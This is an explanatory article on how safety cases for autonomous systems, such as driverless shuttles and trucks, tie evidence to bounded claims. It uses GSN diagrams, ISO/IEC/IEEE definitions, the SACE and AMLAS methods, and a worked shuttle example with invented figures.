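# How safety cases link traceable evidence to bounded claims for autonomous systems

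## What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, and an assessor, ideally independent of that organisation, judges whether the argument holds. The British nuclear industry has worked this way since the 1950s, and the offshore oil, rail, defence and medical device industries have adopted versions of the practice. Developers now write safety cases for self-driving vehicles, mobile robots and other autonomous systems, which can make decisions without direct human control.

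A safety case is a type of assurance case. Assurance cases can also support claims about other properties, such as security or reliability. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard for assurance cases (number 15026-2), describes an assurance case as an auditable artefact that offers "a convincing and sound argument for a claim on the basis of tangible evidence" within a given context.

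In a note to the definition, "sound" has the logician's meaning, which is that the premises are all true and the conclusion cannot be false if they are. Real safety cases rarely meet this standard. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes their arguments as inductive, meaning that the evidence gives strong reason to believe the conclusion without proving it. Some doubt always remains, because nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program.

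The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard fixes the structure of an assurance case and the meaning of its terms, but it places no requirement on the quality of the contents. A developer could therefore conform to the standard and still argue badly, so readers have to decide for themselves whether the evidence is enough.

### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement about a property of the system that can be true or false. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from Adelard, the British firm that developed one of the two common notations, gives the example "System X is adequately safe during the shut down phase of operation". Claims can also be much narrower, such as the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard's example that a memory board fails less than once in a thousand years of use. Engineers support large claims with smaller ones, called sub-claims.

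The argument explains why the evidence and lower claims support a higher claim. It needs its own place in the document because the inference from parts to whole can fail even when every part is fine. Rushby gives the example of an aeroplane: showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe. Some other properties of a whole can be derived from its parts. If three subsystems that run one after another finish within 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the whole finishes within 10, provided that the mechanism joining them adds no more than 1 millisecond, and that condition is part of the argument.

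Evidence is a recorded result, such as a test, analysis, proof or field record, offered to support a claim. Under the standard, each item of evidence has four parts: the artefact, the scope within which it applies, its uncertainty (how credible the source is and how accurate the measurement is), and its assumptions. Evidence from a braking test would therefore include the test report, the road surface it covers, the accuracy of the instruments and the test engineers' assumptions about the tyres.

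Context is the information that fixes what a claim means, such as a definition of a term or a reference to the document that describes the system. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not prove. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a claim that an author asserts without justification becomes an assumption.

### One argument as a diagram

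A long argument is hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw it. Researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for this purpose in the 1990s. Its current rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), SCSC being Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club. The notation has six main elements: goals, strategies, solutions, contexts, assumptions and justifications. All six appear in a small teaching example about an imaginary control system, which Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, reproduce. In outline it looks like this, with G for goal, S for strategy, Sn for solution, C for context, A for assumption and J for justification:

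```
G1 Control system is acceptably safe to operate
   [C1 operating role and context; C2 control system definition]
|
+- G2 All identified hazards eliminated or sufficiently mitigated
|  [C3 tolerability targets; C4 hazards from the hazard analysis]
|  |
|  +- S1 Argument over each identified hazard
|     [A1 all hazards have been identified]
|     +- G4 Hazard H1 eliminated          <- Sn1 formal verification
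|     +- G5 Hazard H2 below 10^-6 a year  <- Sn2 fault tree analysis
|     +- G6 Hazard H3 below 10^-3 a year  <- Sn2 fault tree analysis
|
+- G3 Software developed to the SIL appropriate to the hazards
   [C5 SIL guidelines and processes; C6 identified software hazards]
   |
   +- S2 Argument over the SIL of primary and secondary elements
      [J1 SIL apportionment is correct and complete]
      +- G7 Primary protection system, SIL 4    <- Sn3 process evidence
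      +- G8 Secondary protection system, SIL 2  <- Sn4 process evidence
```

A goal in GSN is a claim, drawn as a rectangle. The top goal, G1, is the general claim that the control system is acceptably safe to operate. G1 has two contexts attached. Without them, "control system" might mean any version of the system, in any role.

G1 then splits into branches, and the left-hand one in the original drawing covers hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a goal follows from the goals beneath it. Strategy S1 is to deal with the three hazards one at a time. The developer claims to have eliminated H1 and cites formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property. The developer also claims that the probability of H2 is below one in a million per year and that the probability of H3 is below one in a thousand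 per year. Both of these claims rest on fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from a hazard to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and calculate how likely those combinations are. In GSN, a reference to evidence is called a solution and drawn as a circle.

The argument depends heavily on assumption A1, shown in an oval marked A. If the analysts overlooked a fourth hazard, every claim below S1 could be true and the system could still be dangerous. Under SCSC's rules, an assumption or a context applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, so authors don't have to restate it lower down. A justification, shown in an oval marked J, is a statement of rationale and applies only to its own element.

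The other branch concerns software. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade of rigour in development, from 1 up to 4. The developer claims level 4 for the primary protection system and level 2 for the secondary one, and cites records of the development process for each. (Yan and colleagues' prose places strategy S2 under hazard H1. It belongs under the software goal, as Rushby's written-out version of the same example confirms.)

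SCSC notes that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth, and that a reader could reasonably ask whether levels 4 and 2 suit the hazards. J1 is only an assertion that they do, and the diagram gives no support for it. Rushby finds the case unpersuasive because G2 is about hazards, G3 is about a method of development, and nothing in the diagram relates the software to H1, H2 or H3. He would move the claims about integrity levels underneath the fault trees, where they become assumptions about how rarely the software fails. He also points out that the argument treats the hazards one by one and ignores combinations of them. Much of the reason for drawing an argument is that an assessor can see its steps and raise objections like these within minutes.

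The other common notation is Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), which Adelard developed. The two notations differ visually mainly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows, but in practice they differ in how much an author must explain. In GSN, an author may connect a goal directly to its sub-goals without a strategy, as happens below G1, and may also leave out justifications. Rushby worries that different readers will then fill the gap with different reasoning. CAE authors put more of their effort into the individual steps. They build arguments from a small set of standard blocks, such as splitting a claim by component or transferring a result from one object to an equivalent one. Each block has a side claim that states why the step is justified. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* often omits these side claims for brevity, but warns that a real application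 would have to state and justify them.

### From boiler codes to structured arguments

Nineteenth-century safety laws required specific remedies rather than an argument that a system was safe. In the Steamboat Act of 1852, the United States Congress required pressure tests and safety valves for boilers. Ten years later, a pump beam broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, suffocating 204 miners. Parliament responded by requiring at least two outlets from every seam. Rules like these did some good. Rushby cites British figures showing that boiler explosions fell from 561 in the decade to 1875 to 317 in the decade to 1895, while working pressures rose steeply. But laws that prescribe remedies for past accidents do not cover new kinds of machines.

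Britain's approach changed with a government committee under Lord Robens, which reported in 1972. The committee argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and let industry choose the method. Accidents then helped the idea spread. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and after a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy, the European Community began to require "safety reports" from hazardous plants. Offshore oil stayed under an older permit system until 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform exploded and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases for the whole sector. Reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade, but this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes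 on the platforms.

These early cases were mostly narratives. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system, and the engineers preparing the safety case found no good way to fit software into a narrative. They decided that the case must contain an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals. Even after that, the argument was often hard to find in the prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid at York complained in 1995 that they had to annotate industrial safety cases to "pull out" the reasoning. GSN and CAE were developed to address this difficulty.

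### What autonomy changes

Traditional safety cases rely heavily on human operators in ways they don't record. A driver who meets thick fog slows down or pulls over, so the car's manufacturer never has to show that the car would notice the fog. Without a driver to fall back on, the developer must show that it would. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the argument near the top into two claims. The first is that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context. The second is that it remains so outside that context, whether a person has taken over or the exit was unplanned.

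For road vehicles, that boundary is usually called the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and light, in which the system is designed to operate autonomously. Hawkins and colleagues use a somewhat broader concept that also includes the system's autonomous capabilities and the scenarios it will encounter.

Assumption A1 is also harder to justify in open environments. An engineer may be able to list every hazard of a control system in a fenced plant, but nobody can be sure that such a list for a city street is complete. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for a further argument, with its own evidence, that the developer has adequately identified the hazardous scenarios.

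Learned components pose a different problem because they have no complete specification to check them against. Engineers usually argue that safety-critical software is correct by showing that each level of the design contains everything in the level above and nothing extra, from the system's requirements down to the running code. This works when someone has written the requirements down. But developers train a pedestrian detector on labelled images, and no document describes what every pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and light. Hawkins and colleagues leave the assurance of such components to a companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems).

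They also leave "sufficiently safe" undefined. Their method assumes that an acceptable definition already exists, though they note that research on the question continues. A developer who writes "the vehicle is safe" at the top of a diagram must also define "safe". That claim is unqualified because it asserts a property without stating any limits. A qualified, or bounded, claim states them. For example, a hypothetical claim about a single requirement might be that software version 4.2 stops the vehicle short of a pedestrian who steps out at least 30 metres ahead, in at least 99.9 per cent of such encounters, with 95 per cent confidence. The claim would cover dry urban roads in daylight, at speeds up to 50 km/h, for the twelve months after release.

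## How a claim of safety is given limits

The vocabulary volume of the international standard for assurance cases, which ISO/IEC/IEEE revised in December 2025, defines a claim as a "true-false statement about the limitations on the values of an unambiguously defined property". A claim about a system therefore specifies a property and limits the values it may take. Under the rest of the definition, the claim also limits the uncertainty about those values and states how long and under what conditions it applies.

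A note to the definition lists seven things a claim may contain: the property, a limit on its value, a limit on the uncertainty about whether the value stays within that limit, a limit on duration, a limit on conditions, and the uncertainty about each of those last two. A claim can leave some of these out. Uncertainty about duration and conditions is easy to forget. For example, a developer may not know how quickly road grit will scratch a camera lens, or whether the road was really dry during a test. The definition in ISO/IEC/IEEE's 2019 edition is almost identical.

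The shortened definition in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) keeps the limits on values and uncertainty but omits duration and conditions. The omission does little harm in a paper about calculating confidence, but it would be serious in a vehicle's safety case, because a braking result from a dry road in June is poor evidence about braking on an icy road in January.

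The standard has no separate entry for the software version, which it includes in the "system-of-interest". Developers of autonomous systems update their software often, so it is safer to name the version. A qualified claim then has six parts: system and version, property, threshold, operating conditions, period of validity, and confidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, has a somewhat different list, which includes the "authority structure", meaning who may interrupt the machine or take over from it. This belongs among the operating conditions, because a claim about a shuttle with an attendant beside the emergency stop does not apply to a shuttle with no attendant.

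### Toulmin's "presumably"

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin had already allowed for hedged conclusions in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, Harry's birth in Bermuda supports the conclusion that he is a British subject, because people born in Bermuda generally are. The rule has exceptions, so Toulmin writes the conclusion as "presumably, Harry is a British subject". He calls "presumably" the qualifier, which expresses how strongly the rule supports the conclusion. The exceptions, such as both of Harry's parents being foreign, go in a separate part of the argument that begins with "unless".

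Toulmin's qualifier therefore matches only confidence, one of the six parts. Limits on weather, route and speed are closer to his "unless", since they mark off the cases in which the inference fails. The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition puts both kinds of limit inside the claim, which has the advantage of making the claim easier to refute. For example, testers can count a shuttle's failures to show that it exceeds a stated rate, but no test can show that it is not "presumably safe".

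Toulmin's arrangement also has an advantage, because his qualifier covers every doubt about the step from evidence to conclusion, including whether the evidence is relevant. A figure such as "95% confidence" usually covers only the chance that a limited number of tests went well by luck. If the testers used mannequins that don't move like real pedestrians, the figure stays at 95%, and the doubt about relevance has to appear elsewhere in the argument.

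### The shuttle claim, phrase by phrase

The following example is invented, including all its numbers. A small driverless shuttle carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital, along Route A. Its developer starts with the unqualified claim "The shuttle is safe for pedestrians" and after some work replaces it with this one:

> Release 4.2 of the shuttle fails to yield to a crossing pedestrian in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, with 95% confidence. This claim applies only on Route A, in daylight and dry weather, at up to 25 km/h, until the next release or 31 December 2027.

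Each phrase removes something from the claim and makes particular evidence relevant.

| Phrase | What it excludes | Evidence it makes relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Release 4.2 | Earlier and later software | Tests of that release, or an argument that an older result still applies |
| on Route A | Other roads, including diversions | A survey of the route and its crossings |
| in daylight and dry weather | Dusk, night, rain and snow | Results with a record of the light and weather |
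| at up to 25 km/h | Any higher speed, even downhill | Stopping distances at 25 km/h and tests of the speed limiter |
| until the next release or 31 December 2027 | Use after whichever date comes first | Data on sensor wear and on planned changes to the route |
| fails to yield to a crossing pedestrian | Cyclists, people walking along the road, passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes | Logged encounters, with a written rule for scoring them |
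| at most 1 in 1,000 encounters | Any promise that failures never happen | Counts of both failures and encounters |
| with 95% confidence | Certainty about the true rate | Enough independent encounters to support the figure |

The exclusions reduce the work needed to support the claim. Ten thousand kilometres of night driving add nothing to this claim, because it excludes night driving. A good result from Route B may help, but only if the developer also argues that the crossings, traffic and pedestrians on the two routes are sufficiently alike.

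These limits also leave a great deal uncovered. The qualified claim does not include a person walking along the edge of the road with their back to the shuttle, though someone who reads "safe for pedestrians" will probably think of that person. The developer needs another claim for them, and others for cyclists and passengers. A qualified claim is usually one of many under a broader goal.

The property can be ambiguous even when it seems simple. If the shuttle stops ten centimetres from a pedestrian's knee, for example, it is unclear whether it yielded. The definition of an encounter matters even more, because encounters are the denominator of the failure rate. If the shuttle fails 5 times in 1,000 crossings, its rate is 1 in 200 and the claim is false. But if the developer also counts everyone who stands on the pavement as the shuttle passes, and the log grows to 10,000 encounters, the same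 5 failures give a rate of 1 in 2,000. The claim then looks true, although the shuttle drives exactly as before. This is why the standard requires an "unambiguously defined" property.

The threshold of 1 in 1,000 is a limit on the shuttle's failure rate. The 95 per cent confidence, which readers often confuse with the threshold, means that the developer's procedure would wrongly pass a shuttle with a failure rate above that limit at most 5 per cent of the time. More testing can raise the confidence without improving the shuttle, and a software fix can improve the shuttle but leave the developer less confident until new test results come in.

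Stating a threshold does not make it acceptable. If 200 pedestrians a day cross in front of the shuttle, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 allows one failure every five days. Most of those failures would not end in a collision, since the pedestrian would usually stop or step back. Whether one failure every five days is tolerable depends on the hazard analysis behind the requirement.

Conditions need definitions as well. The standard's vocabulary describes a condition as a "measurable qualitative or quantitative attribute", and "dry weather" is not yet measurable because it is unclear whether a wet road under a clear sky counts. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. If the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, the robot has no clear point at which to stop. The shuttle's developer might define dry weather as no reading on the rain gauge for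 thirty minutes and no standing water on the route. This definition is somewhat arbitrary, but two people can apply it and get the same answer.

Finally, two kinds of light and two kinds of weather give Route A four combinations of conditions, and the claim covers only dry days. To extend the claim to all four, the developer needs evidence for dry nights, wet days and wet nights. Good results on dry nights and wet days do not show that the shuttle can cope with headlights reflecting off a wet road at night.

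### Where the limits go in GSN

In GSN, an author can write a limit into the goal itself, put it in a context node, or treat it as an assumption. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a consortium that writes guidelines for automotive software, uses the first two together. Its top goal for a transport service is that the responsible parties have taken all appropriate measures to prevent harm to people. The goal covers planned use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only for certain users and environments. Context nodes define each of these limits. For personal transport by road, the intended environment is the public roads in the ODD, and it may include rare places such as a camping pitch in a field. MISRA notes that other authors could define wider or narrower limits.

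Of the six parts, MISRA's goal has a property and operating conditions but no version, period, threshold or confidence. The property is also unusual because it concerns what people have done to prevent harm, while the shuttle claim concerns how often something goes wrong. MISRA deliberately omits risk at this level because developers need it only when they apply product standards. The goal is a reasonable top-level claim, but no road test could refute it directly, so the measurable limits have to come further down in the argument.

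For the shuttle, the top of such an argument could look like this:

```
G1 Within the limits in C1-C3, release 4.2 of the shuttle fails to yield to
   a crossing pedestrian in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters (95% confidence)
   [C1 Route A: map and list of crossings]
   [C2 daylight, dry weather, up to 25 km/h: measurable definitions]
   [C3 valid until the next release or 31 December 2027]
   [A1 encounters in the tests resemble encounters in service]
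```

The consequences differ depending on whether C2 or A1 fails to hold. If it rains, the shuttle is outside C2 and G1 no longer applies, so the operator should stop relying on G1 until the weather clears. If A1 is false, G1 still applies on every dry day but is no longer supported, and the developer has to go back to the tests.

G1 mentions C1 to C3 in its own wording. GSN would also allow it to read "The shuttle yields to crossing pedestrians", with every limit left to the nodes at the side. But if someone then copied the sentence into a tender, a board paper or another company's safety case, the limits would be missing. Even on the original diagram, readers may disagree about what a node does. According to Herd and colleagues, GSN leaves the scope and effect of context on a claim to expert judgement. One reader may take "Route A" as a restriction on the claim, and another as background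 about where the first shuttles will run.

A limit can also be placed too low in the diagram, because a context has no effect on the goals above it. If the developer attaches "dry road" to a sub-goal about braking distance, the parent goal, that the shuttle yields to pedestrians, still covers all weather. That conclusion is too broad, since part of its support covers only dry roads, but the problem is harder to notice because each box is correct on its own.

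Herd and colleagues offer a remedy for assumptions that would work for other limits too. They rewrite a goal G with an assumption A as the conditional claim "G, given A", and carry the condition up to every parent goal until an analyst deliberately removes it. To remove it, the analyst must judge how likely A is and how far G would still hold if A were false. In ordinary probabilities the calculation is:

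P(G) = P(G given A) × P(A) + P(G given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shuttle's developer is 95 per cent sure of G1 if the test encounters resemble real ones and only 20 per cent sure if they don't. The developer puts the chance that they do at 80 per cent. Its overall confidence in G1 is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 80 per cent. If the developer had mentioned A1 only in a side note and left it out of the calculation, it would still have reported 95 per cent.

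The paper itself uses Subjective Logic, a calculus that assigns each statement degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. This distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. In a worked example with mixed evidence, the top goal receives a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21, provided its assumption holds. Confidence in the goal falls as the analysts lower their confidence in the assumption. The inputs are illustrative, and the paper does not check the method against the record of any real system. A real argument would also need many such judgements, often from experts. Even without calculating anything, though, a developer can adopt the main habit of keeping a condition attached to every higher claim that depends on it.

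### Asserted and constrained claims in AI safety cases

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies, most of them about AI, and sorts claims into three types. An assertion-based claim states that a system is safe, either outright or relative to another system, without specific constraints. A constrained claim holds only within defined boundaries, such as text-only input from authorised employees. A capability-based claim relies on the system being unable to do something, such as send commands directly to industrial equipment. For the shuttle, "at up to 25 km/h" is a constraint if the operator only promises to observe it. If a limiter makes higher speeds impossible, the developer can make a capability-based claim instead.

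The review's summary table lists 33 studies with explicit assertion-based claims and 26 with constrained claims, including 20 studies that appear under both headings. The unconstrained type is somewhat more common in the table, but Lee and colleagues write that AI safety cases most commonly take the form of conditional claims. The overlap may explain part of the discrepancy. Lee and colleagues describe an absolute claim as a placeholder for more specific claims beneath it, so a single safety case can contain both types.

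The boundary between the types is also unclear. The example given of an absolute claim, that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents "within approved enterprise environments", is already limited to a particular use and setting. The counts do not measure the share of AI developers who qualify their claims, because fewer than half of the 112 studies appear in the table as explicit examples of any type of claim, and the sample consists largely of academic papers.

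An author who cannot say how safe a system is may still claim that it is no worse than an earlier version or a human. In their review, Lee and colleagues found that such claims often rely on a baseline without describing how well the baseline system has been assured or setting a numerical threshold. For example, "the shuttle yields at least as often as a human driver" is no better defined than "the shuttle is safe" unless it specifies a particular group of drivers, on a comparable road, with the same scoring rule for encounters.

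### Can limits make a claim useless?

A developer who chooses the limits can choose them to suit the results. Suppose the shuttle claim covered only dry Sundays between ten and noon. Almost any competent vehicle would satisfy it, but most of the hospital's patients travel on weekdays. Or suppose the shuttle fails tests at a crossing beside a school, and the developer redefines Route A to exclude that crossing. The claim becomes true although nobody has improved the shuttle, which still has to drive past the school. A shuttle that never left its depot would never fail to yield, but it would carry no patients. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* treats capability and safety as separate requirements because a machine that refuses every task does no useful work.

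This objection is serious, and the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition does not resolve it, because a narrow claim can meet every part of the definition. The argument around the claim has to resolve the objection.

Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to justify the limits with an argument, supported by evidence, that the operating context as defined is sufficient to support safe operation. Comparing the limits with the planned service is a simple way to check whether the claim is useful. If the shuttle's timetable runs for sixteen hours a day, and December daylight in Britain lasts about eight, a claim limited to daylight covers at most half of the winter timetable, and rain may reduce that further. The operator must then shorten the timetable, or the developer needs another claim. MISRA's wording also includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a developer can't exclude passengers who hold the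 doors open just by writing that they should not.

An honest safety claim may have limits that look odd. Hawkins and colleagues mention a system that detects tumours in medical images but suits only patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because the training data covers no others. The gap makes the system awkward to use, and the hospital must make sure that nobody relies on it for a patient of 55, but hiding the gap would be worse.

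If it starts to rain when the shuttle is halfway along Route A, the claim about dry weather no longer applies, but the shuttle is still on a public road with passengers aboard. SACE covers this situation with a separate claim about safety outside the operating context. The method's seventh stage, out-of-context operation assurance, sets out how to support that claim.

Stage 7 divides the claim into three parts. The developer must show that the system detects when it is leaving the ODD (which SACE calls the "operational domain model"), that it follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside the ODD, and that it stays safe while crossing the boundary in either direction.

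Detecting the limits of an ODD is difficult because a machine can only use what its sensors measure. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose ODD sets a maximum intensity of rain. The car cannot measure that exact limit, so it uses the point at which its automatic wipers switch to rapid. This is safe because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. In another example, a drone may fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but it applies a simpler limit of 12 km/h. Margins like these make the usable ODD smaller than the specified one. Developers must also check for late detection, false alarms and rapid switching, in which the system repeatedly hands over control and takes it back as the rain fluctuates around the threshold.

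The guidance models the crossing of the ODD boundary with four states, defined by whether the system is inside or outside the ODD and whether it is operating autonomously. Driving autonomously outside the ODD carries the highest risk and should be brief. A system could enter this state because a flash flood arrives without warning, it detects the boundary too late, or no human is available to take over. Even a human who is present may not help much. Hawkins and colleagues cite about 35 seconds for a driver to regain stable control of a car's steering after a handover. At 25 km/h, the shuttle would travel more than 240 metres in that time.

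The strategy outside the ODD, which they call a minimum risk strategy, depends on the machine. A submersible that sinks too deep can rise again, but a car cannot change extreme weather. Stopping is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a robot may be balancing or carrying a load when it stops, and a shuttle could stop on a level crossing. The shuttle's developer might therefore add a companion claim (also invented): when rain begins on Route A, release 4.2 detects it within 10 seconds and stops the shuttle in a marked bay within two minutes, failing on at most 1 in 100 occasions, with 95% confidence.

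Under the companion claim, a smaller ODD requires more evidence about what happens at its boundary, because the shuttle crosses that boundary more often. A developer who excludes light drizzle to avoid testing in it must instead show that the shuttle can stop safely every time drizzle starts.

This does not fully answer the objection. Hawkins and colleagues accept that analysts can examine only the features of the outside world they can imagine, and that tests can only sample a complicated boundary. The companion claim also has limits, and conditions exist beyond them. But a developer who must defend both claims has much less to gain from setting narrow limits.

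### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving trucks, has widened its limits in public. Its safety case framework starts from the claim that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. That claim is worded without qualification, and the limits appear in the company's announcements about where it operates. In May 2025 Aurora announced that it had completed its safety case for driverless operation and had begun regular deliveries for customers between Dallas and Houston. At first the trucks ran without a driver only by day and in good weather. Later that month the company put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, but said the observer would not drive.

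Aurora then added night driving on the original route before it added a second route. It reported the driverless night runs in its July 2025 letter to shareholders and the second route, between Fort Worth and El Paso, in October.

This order lets the developer reuse evidence. When it adds night driving on a familiar road, it can keep what it knows about the junctions, gradients and lanes, but it needs new results on how well the sensors detect people and debris in the dark. When it adds a new route, it can keep what it knows about the sensors but needs new evidence about the road. If both had changed at once, a failure would have been harder to trace to either.

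Aurora's announcements name the routes and times of day for which it considers its trucks safe enough to drive themselves, but give no failure threshold or level of confidence. An outsider therefore cannot compare that judgement with a measured failure rate from the announcements alone.

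## How hazards are turned into requirements that can be checked

The shuttle claim allows one failure to yield in 1,000 encounters, but the engineers who train the pedestrian detector can't work to that figure because it covers the whole vehicle, including its brakes and path-planning software. They need safety requirements for the detector, which are checkable statements of what it must do to control a hazard. To derive these, a developer starts with the place where the shuttle will run, looks for situations in which the shuttle could hurt someone there, decides what it must do in each, and works out what each component must contribute.

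SACE covers these steps for the whole system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS, the companion method for components that use machine learning. Both methods come from the University of York and divide the work into stages. In each stage, the developer writes certain documents and uses them to complete an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system. The main stages that produce requirements are below, where a "tier" is a level of detail in the design, such as the whole vehicle, a subsystem or a single part.

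| Stage | Inputs | Outputs | Main claim in the argument pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACE 1: operating context | Concept of the system | Autonomous capabilities, ODD, operating scenarios | The context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation |
| SACE 2: hazardous scenarios | ODD, operating scenarios | Analysis of decisions, list of hazardous scenarios | The list contains all hazardous scenarios |
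| SACE 3: safe operating concept | Operating context, hazardous scenarios, definition of "sufficiently safe" | System safety requirements, with reasons | Meeting the requirements sufficiently reduces the risk of each listed scenario |
| SACE 4: safety requirements | Requirements from the tier above, design of this tier | Requirements for this tier, with reasons | The new requirements keep the intent of the old ones |
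| SACE 6: hazardous failures | ODD, design of this tier | Safety analysis, design changes, extra requirements | The developer acceptably manages the design's potential failures |
| AMLAS 1: scope | System safety requirements; descriptions of system, environment and component | Requirements allocated to the learned component | The component satisfies them in the defined environment |
| AMLAS 2: machine learning requirements | Allocated requirements; descriptions of system and environment | Performance and robustness requirements, validation results | The model meets these, and they validly express the allocated ones |

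### From the route to a hazardous scenario

In Stage 1 of SACE, Hawkins and colleagues ask the developer to state which tasks the system performs without human help. An office delivery robot, for instance, may carry packages by itself but rely on a person to load them. The developer then defines the ODD and describes the scenarios that can arise inside it. Choosing the level of detail is hard. "People" is too coarse a category for a shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety, so Hawkins and colleagues list them separately. But every added distinction multiplies the number of combinations, and eventually there are too many to analyse.

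In Stage 2 the developer writes each hazardous scenario in a fixed form: what the system is doing, the state of the environment, and the decision the system makes. One of the shuttle's would be "the shuttle is driving along Route A, a pedestrian is crossing ahead, and the shuttle keeps its speed". To find such scenarios, analysts go through each point at which the software must choose an action, and compare the real situation with what the software has detected. Hawkins and colleagues do this for a robot with an object in its path. A shortened version for the shuttle looks like this:

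| Pedestrian in the path? | Pedestrian detected? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Brake | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Keep speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Keep speed | Collision |
| No | Yes | Brake hard | Passengers may fall, or a following car may hit the shuttle |
| No | No | Keep speed | Safe |

The two collisions have different causes, since the software detects the pedestrian in one but not in the other. Hawkins and colleagues still count them as one hazardous scenario, because they leave detection out of the fixed form and treat it as a possible cause. A requirement to stop for crossing pedestrians therefore covers both collisions, and the developer can't satisfy it with a good detector alone.

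The false alarm needs a separate requirement because a shuttle that braked for every shadow could satisfy the first one. The table omits brake failure because it is not a decision. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the developer also carries out a conventional hazard analysis, which would cover brake failure.

### What the shuttle must do, in metres

The safe operating concept, which the developer writes in Stage 3, consists mainly of system safety requirements. These describe behaviour observable from outside the vehicle and leave the choice of sensors and brakes for later. In one SACE example, a car must keep far enough from the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes. Engineers can calculate the distance from the car's speed, the braking performance of both vehicles and the friction of the road, but they must validate and document each assumption.

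The shuttle needs a similar calculation. Suppose it applies the brakes 0.5 seconds after detecting a pedestrian and then slows at 3 m/s².

```
Speed               25 km/h / 3.6                = 6.94 m/s
Reaction distance   6.94 m/s x 0.5 s             =  3.5 m
Braking distance    (6.94 m/s)^2 / (2 x 3 m/s^2) =  8.0 m
Stopping distance   3.5 m + 8.0 m                = 11.5 m
```

The shuttle must therefore detect a pedestrian at least 11.5 metres away. The developer adds a margin, say 3.5 metres, and sets the requirement at 15 metres. The margin would cover another half-second of delay or braking at only 2.1 m/s², but not both.

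The shuttle needs 11.5 metres to stop, so even a perfect detector will not help if someone steps out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead. The developer has to limit the speed beside parked vehicles. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 15 km/h the shuttle stops within 5.0 metres. "No faster than 15 km/h where parked vehicles hide the kerb" becomes another system safety requirement.

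The shuttle takes 2.8 seconds to stop from 25 km/h, and in that time a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 4 metres. The shuttle may therefore have to start braking for a person who is still on the pavement, so its planning software must predict who is about to cross.

The developer can also define a reduced operating domain, a smaller set of conditions for use after something has failed. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue at low speed to take its passengers to safety. Based on the figures above, with short-range sensors that reach 8.5 metres, the shuttle could travel at 15 km/h and keep the same 3.5-metre margin.

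### Dividing the failure allowance

In Stage 4 the developer turns the system requirements into requirements for components, and repeats this at each tier of the design. The failure allowance has to be divided too. One failure in 1,000 encounters is the same as 10 in 10,000, and the shuttle's developer might divide those 10 as follows:

| Part | Failures allowed per 10,000 encounters | Example |
|---|---|---|
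| Perception | 5 | The software has not detected the pedestrian by 15 metres |
| Planning | 2 | It detects the pedestrian but wrongly predicts that they will wait |
| Braking | 1 | The brakes act late or too weakly |
| Reserve | 2 | An unlisted cause, or parts that work alone but not together |

The split is a judgement, and perception gets the largest share because it is the hardest part to get right. Adding the shares is safe even if the failures are related. In symbols, for failures A, B and C:

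P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

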